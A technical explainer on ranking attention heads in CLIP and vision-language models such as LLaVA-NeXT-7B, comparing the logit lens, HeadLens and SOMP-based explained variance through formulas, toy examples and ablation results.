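$$F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( s_i^{+} - \max_j s_{ij}^{-} \right)$$

where $s_i^{+}$ is the similarity between caption *i* and its own image, and $s_{ij}^{-}$ is its similarity to a wrong image *j* from a changing set of difficult alternatives. A second version gives each head an adjustable suppression factor and trains these factors by gradient descent, with the rest of CLIP fixed. It took minutes, whereas the genetic algorithm took between half an hour and three hours.

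The genetic algorithm suppressed between 28% and 40% of the heads, depending on the model. The largest Chinese model gained the most in Lin and colleagues' tests, with mean recall rising 11.1 points on a collection that included the 1,000 pairs used for the search. On that model's separate test set, the gain was 6.7 points. English models improved less, typically by one to three points. For ImageNet classification, the researchers added 500 image–label pairs to the search data, and accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

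Retrieval improved for everyday photographs, but for pictures of computer code, calculations and Chinese text it fell from an already poor 17.1% to about 14.5%. A head can therefore be harmful for one set of images and useful for another. In the English models, the search suppressed more heads in the shallow and deep layers than in the middle. Direct contributions are also concentrated in the deep layers, so a head can contribute directly to the image vector and still make the result worse.

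### The logit lens for one head

A generative model has no text encoder that turns a description into a vector comparable with its head outputs. It does have the unembedding matrix, whose rows can take the place of CLIP's text vectors. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post on GPT models, applying the final unembedding step to the residual vectors of earlier layers. The same multiplication works for the output $o_h$ of a single head:

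$$\ell_h = U o_h, \qquad \ell_{h,t} = u_t \cdot o_h$$

Here $U$ is the unembedding matrix, $u_t$ is its row for token *t*, and $\ell_{h,t}$ is the token's logit under the lens. Researchers can list the tokens with the highest logits or look up only the class names.

The multiplication leaves out the model's final normalisation. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, this step divides the last residual vector by a single number *s*, the root mean square of its coordinates, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which together form a vector *g*. If *s* keeps the value it had in the complete run, the head's direct contribution to the logit of token *t* at the last position is

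$$z_{h,t} = \frac{u_t \cdot (g \odot o_h)}{s}$$

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Adding these values for all heads, all feed-forward blocks and the starting vector gives the model's actual logit exactly.

Leaving out *s* doesn't change the ranking of heads for a single image, since they share one *s*. Across many images, it gives more influence to images with a large *s*. Leaving out *g* can change the ranking even for one image, because *g* stretches some coordinates more than others. A third option is to normalise each head's output by its own size. This discards the difference between strong and weak heads, so the results no longer add up to the model's logits.

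The direct contribution describes how the model produced its logits in one particular run. Even the exact version doesn't predict the effect of ablating a head, because removing the head changes *s* and what later layers receive.

### From logits to a ranking

To use the logit lens as a baseline for their own method, Basile and colleagues needed a single score per head. They took the average logit that the lens gives to the target words. For classification, the procedure has four steps:

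1. Run the model on a set of images and record every head's output.
2. Multiply each output by the unembedding rows for the class names.
3. Average the resulting logits over all class names and all images.
4. Sort the heads by this average and take the top *k*.

For *n* images and a set *C* of class-name tokens, the score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{n|C|} \sum_{x} \sum_{t \in C} u_t \cdot o_h(x) = \bar{u}_C \cdot \bar{o}_h$$

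The equation's right-hand side is the dot product of the average class-name row $\bar{u}_C$ and the head's average output $\bar{o}_h$, so the score depends only on the average of the head's outputs. If the head produced that average vector for every image, its score would be the same, even though its output would carry no information about the images. TextSpan instead subtracts the average first and examines only the variation.

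For images, Basile and colleagues average each head's output over the image tokens before analysing it. The score therefore measures how closely the head's outputs at those tokens resemble class names, not the head's direct contribution to the answer, which the model computes at the last position. The outputs at the image tokens can affect the answer only if a later head moves that information to the last position.

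Averaging over image tokens may also hide small objects. An object that covers 30 of 576 patches supplies about 5% of the average. This is less of a problem for textures and aerial views, which usually fill the image.

Another way to combine examples is to take the five highest-ranked tokens from each example and list the tokens that appear most often. Basile and colleagues did this for heads of Mistral-7B, using text trivia questions. For a head they associate with months, the list was "Sunday", "breakfast", "Oct", "October" and "February". For a head they associate with nationalities, it contained "American" twice, "Americans", "America" and "California". Such a list gives some idea of the head's subject, but near-duplicates take up much of it.

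### Where the average logit misleads

A head that raises the logits of all class names equally can rank highly. Suppose the only classes are "forest" and "river". The table gives the logits that two heads add for an image of each class.

| | Forest image: "forest" | Forest image: "river" | River image: "forest" | River image: "river" | Average logit | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
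| Head A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Head B | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The average logit puts head A first, but A doesn't help the model choose between the two names. Head B does, and its score is zero. The remedy is to replace the average logit with a logit difference, computed from the correct class *y* and the other classes:

$$D_h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_x \left( u_{y(x)} - \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{t \in C,\, t \neq y(x)} u_t \right) \cdot o_h(x)$$

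Anything that a head adds equally to the logits of all class names cancels out. Unlike the average logit, the calculation requires the correct class of each image, and the choice of rival classes can affect the result. A head that separates forests from motorways may not separate forests from pastures, and confusing those two might be the only mistake the model is likely to make.

Head A may still matter for accuracy, because it makes the model more likely to answer with a listed name. If these are direct contributions at the answer position, inverting the head's output lowers the logits of both names by 6 relative to the rest of the vocabulary. If accuracy then fell under ablation, this would seem to confirm the ranking, even though the head did not help recognise the image.

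Basile and colleagues found a similar lack of specificity in text. They used the average logit to find heads for country names in Mistral-7B, then inverted the highest-ranked ones. The model got worse at trivia questions with a country as the answer, but it got about as much worse at other trivia questions.

The score also depends on the length of the head's output, because a dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. With an unembedding row of length 1, a head output of length 10 and a cosine of 0.05 gives a logit of 0.5. An output of length 1 and a cosine of 0.4 gives a logit of 0.4, though it points much more clearly towards the word. Ranking the larger logit first is correct for a direct contribution at the answer position, because the model adds up logits rather than cosines, but it is misleading as a sign of specialisation. Ranking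 by cosine alone could put a head with a tiny output first.

Class names that consist of several tokens are harder to score. Each MNIST digit needs one token, but a name such as "permanent crop" needs at least two. Scoring only the first token fits the position where the answer begins, but it can't distinguish "speed limit 30" from "speed limit 50", which start with the same token. Scoring all the tokens counts "crop", which also occurs in "annual crop", and fragments that belong to many unrelated words. For captions by Gemma3-12B, Basile and colleagues restricted their list of sentiment words to single tokens because their method would otherwise have selected heads that specialise in individual letters. The same error can occur with the logit lens, which uses the same rows.

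Logit differences still miss the effects that heads have through later layers. The hypothetical head that distinguishes threes from eights by writing in a third coordinate scores zero on both measures, even if later layers rely on it. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out indirect effects is a limitation of their analysis. It matters less for them because they describe only late heads in CLIP, which have few layers after them. It matters more for a ranking of all 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, many of which come before most of the decoder's layers.

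### Reading words from image tokens

Applying the lens at image tokens also assumes that the vectors there can be read as words, even though the decoder is trained to predict text, not to name what a patch contains. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to LLaVA 1.5, using the whole residual vector at each image token rather than single heads. They were surprised to find that the vectors became increasingly aligned with words for what the patches showed through successive layers. They extended the analysis to Qwen2-VL-2B to check whether the findings held outside the LLaVA family.

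Neo and colleagues also tested whether the model used these positions. When they disabled the image tokens covering an object and the tokens next to them, about 33 tokens on average, the model became much worse at identifying the object. Disabling 40 random tokens, or 40 tokens chosen with a standard gradient method, had a smaller effect. This is evidence that information about an object stays largely in the patches that show it. Some information about the whole picture, such as the number of objects, turned up in background tokens, but they caution that this might be a by-product of how the language model processes text.

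Both findings are about positions, so they don't identify which heads matter. A residual vector that the logit lens decodes as "dog" contains the outputs of all previous layers, and the decoded word doesn't show which of them it came from. To find which components contribute to the answer, researchers have to measure what each one adds at the position where the model produces the answer. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) does this for whole attention layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, by computing how much each layer adds to the logit of the object's name.

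The logit lens usually reveals little in the early layers. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), LLaVA's tokens for a plate in a photograph yielded nothing informative at first, and decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. *LatentLens* (2026) compares several combinations of language model and vision encoder. In every combination, the logit lens made fewer than 25% of image tokens interpretable in the lower layers. In those built on the language model OLMo, it made 60% to 80% interpretable at layers 24 and 30.

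The early layers may lack the information, or they may encode it in directions that don't match the unembedding rows. *LatentLens* supports the second explanation for at least some models. Another method, EmbeddingLens, made 34% to 62% of image tokens interpretable in the OLMo-based models from the input layer onward. *LatentLens* concludes that earlier lenses underestimate how interpretable image tokens are. A ranking by average logit is therefore likely to favour late heads, partly because their outputs are in directions that match the unembedding rows.

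Decoding late layers can also mislead. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches at layers 26 to 28 mostly decoded to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component that the patch vectors shared with text in general, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". Shared components are also a problem for head outputs, because averaging a head's outputs over images keeps what those outputs have in common.

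### Learned translators and HeadLens

Some methods address the mismatch in early layers by learning a translation into the final layer's format. The tuned lens (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) fits a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that a prediction decoded from that layer is close to the model's final prediction. It operates on whole residual vectors. The Attention Lens (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate linear translator for each head.

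Basile and colleagues consider the Attention Lens too resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a translator from one vector of 4,096 numbers to another has about 17 million weights. One translator per layer would total roughly 0.5 billion weights, but one per head would total 17 billion, more than twice the size of the model. Translators that start from each head's attention vector, which has only 128 numbers, could bring the total back to about 0.5 billion. Researchers would still have to train 1,024 translators on suitable data, whereas the logit lens needs no training.

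Training also changes what the result means, because a translator trained to predict the final answer can use any pattern in the head's output that correlates with that answer. For the head that writes in the third coordinate, it would learn that a positive value means "three" and a negative value means "eight". The head would no longer score zero, but its score would show only that the information is available, not that later layers use it. *Counting Circuits* similarly criticizes the Attention Lens, arguing that forcing each head to imitate the final output may hide the head's own role.

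*Counting Circuits* proposes an intermediate solution called HeadLens and applies it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It computes the output of a single head, passes it through a translator of the tuned-lens type, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix:

$$\ell_h = U\,(A\, o_h + b) + c$$

Here *A* and *b* are the translator's matrix and constant vector, and *c* is a constant that some models add to their logits. HeadLens doesn't need a separate translator for every head. But the formula adds *b* in full whatever the size of the head's output, so when the output is very small, the decoded words come mostly from *b* and would be much the same for any other such head using that translator. Decoding a vector of zeros and subtracting the result would remove this effect.

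The researchers score each head on the proportion of its ten highest-ranked tokens that refer to visual features, such as colour and shape, and on the proportion that refer to numbers. They don't treat either score as proof that a head is important. To classify a head as part of the counting process, they also consider how much it attends to the image and how much the answer's logit difference changes when they replace the head's output with its output for a different number of objects. In that last test, 43 of the 784 heads had a notable positive effect.

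Heads that have a high number score and attend strongly to the image lie mostly in layers 18 to 24, and *Counting Circuits* concludes that they turn visual information into numbers. Later heads with high number scores attend mainly to text, and the paper describes them as collecting information that earlier layers have already placed in the residual stream. Heads whose tokens describe visual features occur mostly in layer 1, where an untrained logit lens usually reveals little.

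The examples also show a weakness of any fixed word list. For one head in layer 19 and another in layer 26, the highest-ranked token was the Chinese character for "three". A ranking based only on English number words would miss that token, although the English word may have scored well too. Another head in layer 26 decoded to "1" whenever the picture contained any object. A tally of number words would make it look like a counting head, but its output indicates only that an object is present.

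## Ranking heads by how much of their output class words explain

Ranking heads by average logit favours those whose output vectors have large norms. Basile and colleagues' main method instead ranks heads by the share of their output that a combination of class-word directions can reproduce.

The method needs images and a list of class names, but no labels and no training:

1. Run the model on *n* images and record every head's output at the image tokens.
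2. Average each head's outputs over the image tokens, which leaves one vector per image.
3. Keep only the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to the class names.
4. Use SOMP, typically with 50 iterations, to approximate each head's *n* vectors by combinations of those rows.
5. Compute the fraction of the head's variance that the approximation explains, sort the heads by it and take the top *k*.

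In the classification prompt, the image comes before the question and class names. The decoder attends only to current and earlier tokens, so a head's outputs at the image tokens are the same whether the model has to name a digit or write a caption. The task affects the score only through the choice of images and the word list.

Averaging a head's output over the image tokens can greatly change its score, because components that differ between tokens partly cancel. Suppose the class words are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a head outputs (1, 0, 4) at half of the image tokens and (1, 0, −4) at the other half. Class words explain 1/17 of the squared length at each token, but all of it for the average, which is (1, 0, 0).

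### How SOMP chooses words

SOMP stands for Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit. Mallat and Zhang introduced matching pursuit in 1993 to approximate a signal with a few vectors from a fixed dictionary. The algorithm picks the vector that has the largest dot product with the signal, subtracts that vector's contribution and repeats on what remains. Orthogonal matching pursuit also recalculates the coefficients of all the chosen vectors after each pick. The simultaneous version, which Tropp, Gilbert and Strauss published in 2006, approximates many signals at once, using the same vectors for all of them but separate coefficients for each.

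Here the signals are one head's outputs for *n* images, stacked as the rows of a matrix *H*. The dictionary $U_C$ contains the unembedding rows for the set *C* of class-name tokens. Signal-processing papers call the part not yet reproduced the residual. To avoid confusion with the residual stream, the term here is remainder, written *R*. At the start, $R^0 = H$ and the set of chosen tokens, $J^0$, is empty. Iteration *t* first selects the token whose row has the largest total dot product with the remainder, ignoring signs:

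$$p^t = \arg\max_{j \in C} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| u_j \cdot r_i^t \right|, \qquad J^{t+1} = J^t \cup \{p^t\}$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the remainder for image *i*. The algorithm then refits all the coefficients by least squares, using every token chosen so far, and updates the remainder:

$$W^t = \arg\min_W \left\| H - W\,U_{J^{t+1}} \right\|_F, \qquad R^{t+1} = H - W^t\,U_{J^{t+1}}$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If $R$ is the remainder after the last iteration, the score of head *h* is

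$$E_h = 1 - \frac{\|R\|_F^2}{\|H\|_F^2}$$

This is the version without centring, which means that the calculation doesn't subtract the head's average output first.

The refit matters because unembedding rows are generally not perpendicular to one another. Suppose the rows are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head output is (1, 1). The second row has the larger dot product, 1.4, so the algorithm picks it first and leaves a remainder of (0.16, −0.12). Basic matching pursuit would next subtract 0.16 times the first row, which still leaves (0, −0.12). Refitting changes the coefficients to 0.25 for the first row and 1.25 for the second, which reproduces the output exactly. After a refit, the remainder is perpendicular to every chosen row, so the algorithm doesn't pick the same token again while another one can still reduce the remainder.

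Because of a misprint, the pseudocode in the appendix of Basile and colleagues' paper refits with the old set $J^t$ instead of $J^{t+1}$. A program that followed it would pick every token twice, because the remainder wouldn't change after a token's first pick, so 50 iterations would yield only 25 tokens. The equations in the main text use the right set, and Maiorca (2026) corrects the pseudocode in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same method.

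### Describing a head with the full vocabulary

SOMP can also search the whole unembedding matrix to describe a head without a topic chosen in advance. Basile and colleagues did this for heads in Mistral-7B, using trivia questions and averaging over the tokens of each prompt. For the months head, the first five tokens were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", while the logit lens list included stray words like "breakfast". For the nationality head, SOMP picked "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English" instead of several variants of "America".

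The difference was even clearer for a head they associate with numbers. The logit lens list contained two digits, the letter "u" twice and the letter "n". SOMP's list was "9", "1", "3", "7" and "five".

The refit helps explain why SOMP's lists contain fewer near-duplicates. Once "American" is in the set, the remainder has no component along its row. If the row for "Americans" points in a similar direction, its dot product with the remainder is small, so a different nationality is more likely to be picked next. TextSpan, which Maiorca calls a close relative of SOMP, avoids repetition in a similar way when it describes CLIP's heads.

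The researchers selected these four heads as examples, and the lists don't show how much of each head's output the five tokens explain. The topic labels are also approximate. The first token for the "politics" head was "COVID", ahead of "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton".

### When there are fewer words than iterations

For some classification datasets, SOMP has nothing to choose between in the end. MNIST and SVHN have ten classes, and each digit needs one token. With ten rows in the dictionary, SOMP has used all of them after ten iterations, and the other 40 change nothing. The order of selection no longer matters. The approximation is the plain projection of the head's outputs onto the space that the class words span:

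$$\hat{H} = H\,U_C^\top \left( U_C U_C^\top \right)^{-1} U_C$$

This formula assumes that no row is a combination of the others. A single least-squares fit gives the same score, so on a dataset like MNIST any advantage over the average logit comes from measuring a proportion rather than from the greedy search. Maiorca writes that the number of iterations equals the number of directions selected, which is possible only if the list has at least that many words.

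EuroSAT also has ten classes. Their names contain more than ten tokens in total, but probably still fewer than 50. GTSRB, RESISC45 and DTD have 43, 45 and 47 classes, so with one token per class they would also have fewer tokens than SOMP has iterations. But many of their class names consist of several tokens. If the dictionary includes all of these tokens, it may have more than 50 rows, and the score then depends on which rows SOMP selects.

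Basile and colleagues describe the dictionary as the tokens corresponding to the class names, but do not say whether a name split into several tokens contributes only the first or all of them. The single-token restriction they added for Gemma3-12B's captions suggests that their other dictionaries included fragments of words. Tokenizers also often have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and for its capitalised form. Each token has its own unembedding row, so these choices can change the ranking, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to check how the released code handles them.

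### How the score relates to the logit lens

Basile and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of the logit lens, which they consider equivalent to one step of matching pursuit on one example. For a single head output *h* and the full unembedding matrix, the first iteration computes $u_j \cdot h$ for every token *j*, which is the token's logit under the lens. SOMP extends this calculation to many examples and several directions.

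The equivalence applies to the dot products, but the two methods don't always pick the same token first. The logit lens ranks tokens by logit, from highest to lowest. Matching pursuit picks the token with the largest absolute logit, so its first pick may have a strongly negative logit. If a head gives "forest" a logit of 2 and "river" a logit of −3, the logit lens lists "forest" first, while matching pursuit picks "river".

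SOMP may also fail to pick the row that explains the most, because unembedding rows can differ in length and the pseudocode doesn't rescale them. Matching pursuit normally uses dictionary vectors of equal length, so that the vector with the largest dot product also explains the most. For example, if the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 1) and a head's output is (1, 2), the dot products are 3 and 2. SOMP picks the first row, which explains one fifth of the output's squared length, although the second would explain four fifths. This doesn't affect the final score if SOMP eventually uses every row, but it can when the list is longer than the number of iterations.

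The two rankings for a class list use the same raw material. Let *M* be the table of logits that the lens gives, with one row per image and one column per class token:

$$M = H\,U_C^\top$$

The average-logit score is the mean of all the entries in *M*. When SOMP uses every class token, the explained-variance score is

$$E_h = \frac{\text{tr}\left( M\,G^{-1} M^\top \right)}{\|H\|_F^2}, \qquad G = U_C U_C^\top$$

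Here, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix *G* contains the dot products between class-word rows, and its inverse corrects for their lengths and any overlap between them. If the rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the numerator is the sum of the squared logits.

Squaring removes the sign, so reversing a head's output changes its average logit from, say, 2 to −2 but leaves its explained variance the same. The denominator removes the overall length. If every output of a head becomes ten times as long, the average logit grows by a factor of ten, but $E_h$ doesn't change because both parts of the fraction grow by a factor of 100. Differences in length between images still matter, because images that produce longer outputs contribute more to both sums.

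### Two heads that change places

Suppose the class words are "forest", with direction (1, 0, 0), and "river", with direction (0, 1, 0). Image 1 shows a forest and image 2 shows a river. Head A outputs (3, 0, 4) for image 1 and (0, 2, 4) for image 2. Head B outputs (1, 0, 0) for image 1 and (0, −0.5, 0) for image 2.

For head A, the totals in SOMP's first iteration are 3 for "forest" and 2 for "river", so it picks "forest". The remainder is then (0, 0, 4) for image 1 and (0, 2, 4) for image 2. The second iteration adds "river" and leaves (0, 0, 4) for both images. The outputs have a total squared length of 25 + 20 = 45, of which 32 remains, so

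$$E_A = 1 - \frac{32}{45} = \frac{13}{45} \approx 0.29$$

The average class logit is (3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1.25.

Head B's outputs contain only class-word directions, so its explained variance is 1. Its average logit is only (1 + 0 + 0 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.125. The average logit ranks A first, with a value ten times B's, while explained variance ranks B first, with a value more than three times A's.

Head A is more useful than head B if these are direct contributions at the answer position. Head A raises the correct class by 3 on one image and by 2 on the other. Head B raises "forest" by 1 on the forest image but lowers "river" by 0.5 on the river image. Explained variance can't detect this error because the calculation uses neither the sign nor the labels. A head that wrote "river" for every forest image and "forest" for every river image would also get a score of 1.

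The example also shows a risk in testing this ranking by sign inversion. Inverting head A lowers the correct logit by 6 on image 1 and by 4 on image 2. Inverting head B lowers it by 2 on image 1 and raises it by 1 on image 2. A head with a small output made up entirely of class words can therefore rank first but have little effect on accuracy. The connection between a score and the answer is even less direct in a real ranking, which Basile and colleagues compute from averaged image tokens.

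One way to keep the length is to drop the denominator and rank heads by the squared length that class words explain. Head A would then score 13 and head B 1.25. This score would still not distinguish a correct class from a wrong one, which requires the logit difference and its labels.

### Subtracting the average output

Variance normally means variation around an average, but the pseudocode uses the head's raw outputs without subtracting their average. Basile and colleagues give no separate formula for the fraction they use to rank heads. The released code would show which version produced their rankings. The difference can be large, as head A shows.

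Head A's average output is (1.5, 1, 4). Subtracting it leaves (1.5, −1, 0) for image 1 and (−1.5, 1, 0) for image 2. The third coordinate becomes 0 because it was 4 for both images, and class words explain all of the rest. Centring therefore raises A's score from 0.29 to 1, the same as B's.

Centring also changes the result for a head that produces the same vector for every image. In the table, head C always outputs (2, 2, 0).

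| Head | Average logit | Explained variance, raw | Explained variance, centred | Correct minus wrong logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 | 0.29 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 1 | undefined | 0 |

Head C provides no information about the image, yet it has the highest average logit and a perfect raw explained-variance score. After centring, its outputs are all zero, so there is no variance to explain. A program would have to set its score to zero or exclude the head.

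In a real model, the constant part of a head's output may be much larger than the part that varies. If the constant part accounts for 90% of the total squared length, variation between images can add at most 0.1 to the raw score when SOMP uses the whole word list. The raw score would then mostly reflect the output that the head writes regardless of the image. That may help find heads that keep the answer on topic, but the centred score better measures whether a head uses class words to respond to differences between images.

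The head that distinguishes threes from eights in a coordinate with no class word has zero explained variance, with or without centring. Both versions therefore miss this head, even if a later layer depends on it.

### How much chance explains

A low explained-variance score can still be well above chance because the residual stream has so many dimensions. If a signal spreads evenly over *d* dimensions, a space spanned by *m* word directions explains on average

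$$E_{\text{chance}} = \frac{m}{d}$$

If a head's output in LLaVA-NeXT-7B were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, ten directions would hold about 0.24% of it (10 / 4,096), and 50 directions would hold 1.2%. A head that scores 5% on ten digit words therefore has about twenty times as much of its output in those directions as an even spread would give.

Real head outputs don't spread evenly. A head in LLaVA-NeXT-7B computes its output from an attention vector of 128 numbers, so its outputs span at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions. In an extreme case, a head's output might always lie along one direction. If that direction were random, the head's expected score on ten words would still be 0.24%, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 percentage points. The highest score among 1,024 such heads would be around 0.7%.

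Longer word lists produce higher scores, so a head's score on the ten digits isn't comparable with its score on dozens of texture words. When the list is longer than 50, the chance level also rises above 1.2%, because SOMP picks rows that suit each head. Ranking heads on the same list avoids most of this problem.

Unembedding rows are not random directions either. If many of them share a component, a head that writes along it will score well on almost any list of words. A stronger baseline is the same head's score on random lists of the same number of tokens. If ten digit words explain 5% of a head's output and ten arbitrary words explain 4%, the head is barely specific to digits, even though both scores are far above 0.24%.

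As another control, Maiorca included 10,000 images of random pixel values when comparing how heads in OpenCLIP-L, a version of CLIP, respond to different datasets. One head in layer 23, whose text descriptions were about numbers, stood out on both digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN. Another head in the same layer stood out on both and on the random images, which suggests that it isn't specific to digits.

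### Keywords instead of class names

Basile and colleagues also tested a version of the ranking that doesn't need the class names. They gave each image to Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a separate vision-language model, and asked for exactly five keywords that would help to index or describe the image on the web. The prompt required lowercase keywords of one or two words, based only on clearly visible objects, actions or settings, and didn't mention the classes or the classification task. They combined the keywords for each dataset into a list, then ran SOMP with the unembedding rows for those keywords instead of the rows for the class names.

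This version measures something broader. For photographs of handwritten digits, a model might return keywords such as "handwriting" or "black background", which describe nearly every image in the dataset and don't help tell a three from an eight. A head whose output these words explain would score well. Keywords can also include useful evidence that the class names leave out, such as "trees" for a forest or "water" for a river.

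The researchers call this setting task-agnostic because the external model is given no information about the task. The word list can still contain information about the classes, since the model may well return "seven" as a keyword for an image of a handwritten seven. The list can also be long, with up to 5,000 keywords from a thousand images, though many will be repeats. SOMP's 50 iterations are therefore more likely to leave some words out than with a list of ten class names.

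How much the class names help may depend on the dataset. Maiorca's thesis reports a related comparison in OpenCLIP-L, using a different score. It ranks heads by how strongly their direct contributions correlate with the model's final image vector, first using the complete vectors and then using only the part that lies in the space of the class descriptions. For each ranking, the classifier kept the contributions of the top 5% of heads and discarded all others. Restricting the comparison to the class space raised accuracy on the two digit datasets, from 74% to 84% on MNIST and from 48% to 57% on SVHN, but made almost no difference on the other datasets. Average accuracy over all ten datasets rose from 71% to 73%.

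For other experiments, Basile and colleagues used existing lists of colour and sentiment words to edit image captions, and compiled a list of quantity words by hand. To find heads associated with toxic language in Mistral-7B, they had a Llama model extract offensive words from Mistral's responses.

### Linearity and the word list

Basile and colleagues name two limitations of the ranking. SOMP approximates a head's output as a weighted sum of fixed directions, so it may miss nonlinear structure. An incomplete or noisy word list can also make the ranking favour heads for the wrong concepts.

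Maiorca provides some evidence on the linearity of head outputs from five types of vision transformer, including CLIP and DINOv2, using 80,000 ImageNet images. For each head, the thesis compares two estimates of how many dimensions the outputs occupy. The first is linear and counts the principal components (straight directions of greatest variation) needed to explain 99% of the variance. The second, TwoNN, also works for data on a curved surface. The ratio of the first estimate to the second grew with depth, which suggests that outputs in later layers lie on more curved surfaces.

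In vision encoders, the first principal component explained about half of the variance in early layers but only about 10% in late ones. These measurements don't show whether heads in a generative model's decoder follow the same pattern, or how strong it would be there. If decoder heads do follow it, a few well-chosen words could explain much of an early head's output, whereas a late head might need many more words for the same score.

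Explained variance also gives most weight to the directions in which a head's outputs are largest. For each head in the last four layers of OpenCLIP-L, Maiorca selected five text descriptions with TextSpan, then another five with orthogonal matching pursuit using only the first principal component. The two lists were almost the same for some heads and clearly different for others. A single direction is therefore enough to characterise some heads, while others need several. In either kind of head, a weak signal that separates two similar classes may account for very little of the total variance, and would barely affect the head's rank.

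The toxicity experiment suggests that an incomplete word list can still find useful heads. Basile and colleagues left some toxic words out of the list used to select heads, then inverted the selected heads and counted how often Mistral-7B produced the omitted words. With 32 heads, the count fell to 0.72 of its original value on one set of prompts and 0.56 on another, compared with medians of 1.21 and 1.02 for random heads. With 8 selected heads, the count on the first set didn't change. But toxic words probably have more in common than class names do, so a head that promotes one insult may promote others. A head for "forest" needn't have anything to do with "river", so SOMP could overlook the heads for a class that is missing from the list.

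## Explained variance against the logit lens at 8, 16 and 32 heads

Basile and colleagues compared explained variance with the average logit on LLaVA-NeXT-7B and six classification datasets. For each dataset, they ranked the decoder's 1,024 heads by each measure, inverted the top 8, 16 or 32 heads of each ranking, and had the model classify the images. As a control, they inverted ten layer-matched random sets for each SOMP selection.

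The table gives normalised accuracy, with medians for the random sets. Results for the random sets varied most on traffic signs at 32 heads, where the middle half ranged from 0.50 to 0.95. The paper does not report the means in the last column, which are calculated from its published values.

| Heads | Ranking | MNIST | SVHN | EuroSAT | RESISC45 | DTD | GTSRB | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
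| 8 | SOMP | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 8 | Logit lens | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 8 | Random | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 16 | SOMP | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 16 | Logit lens | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 16 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 32 | SOMP | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
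| 32 | Logit lens | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 32 | Random | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Inverting the SOMP heads lowered accuracy more than inverting the logit lens heads in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was DTD at 8 heads, where neither set had much effect. The average gap between the two rankings shrank from 0.19 at 8 heads to 0.16 at 16 and 0.14 at 32.

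SOMP's 17 wins in 18 comparisons are weaker evidence than they would be if the comparisons were independent. The top 8 heads are also in the top 16 and the top 32, so the three budgets aren't separate tests. The six datasets aren't fully independent either, since two show digits and two show land from above. SOMP won on all six at 16 heads and again at 32. If the rankings were equally good, SOMP would win all six at a given budget one time in 64, or one time in 16 if each pair of similar datasets counts as one.

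Four of the 17 wins are also small, at 0.04 or less, and Basile and colleagues give error bars only for the random sets. For comparison, an accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The larger gaps, such as 0.28 against 0.73 on MNIST at 16 heads, are far too big to be sampling noise.

### Where the gap closes

On MNIST, the two rankings eventually reduce accuracy to nearly the same level, but the logit lens needs more heads to do so. Its first 8 heads had no effect on accuracy, whereas the first 8 SOMP heads reduced it by almost a third. At 32 heads, accuracy under both rankings is close to the chance level for ten classes, which is at least 0.10, so neither can reduce it much further than the other.

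The gap on RESISC45 also closes at 32 heads, but chance can't explain that, because guessing among 45 classes would usually score far lower than 0.46. Intervening on the top 16 logit lens heads didn't reduce accuracy, but intervening on the top 32 cut it by more than half. At least one influential head must therefore rank between 17th and 32nd on that list. The two methods may select many of the same heads in a different order, but Basile and colleagues don't report the overlap.

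*Gaze Heads* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared three rankings based on attention to the image in Qwen3-VL-8B. The three top-ten lists shared almost no heads, and the choice of ranking mattered most when few heads were selected. With enough heads, every reasonable ranking produced the same effect. Comparing SOMP and the logit lens only at 32 heads would have made the logit lens look about as good as SOMP on MNIST and RESISC45.

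On DTD, the logit lens didn't find influential heads at any budget. Inverting the 32 heads it selected left accuracy at 1.02, while inverting the 32 SOMP heads lowered it to 0.58. DTD accounts for more than half of the total gap between the two methods at 32 heads, and without it the average gap falls from 0.14 to 0.08.

One possible reason is that the average-logit score depends only on the average of the class-word rows. The ten digits are similar words, so their average probably still points towards digits in general. The 47 texture names have less in common, so their average may not point towards anything in particular. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the names in RESISC45 are also varied and the logit lens did eventually find influential heads for them.

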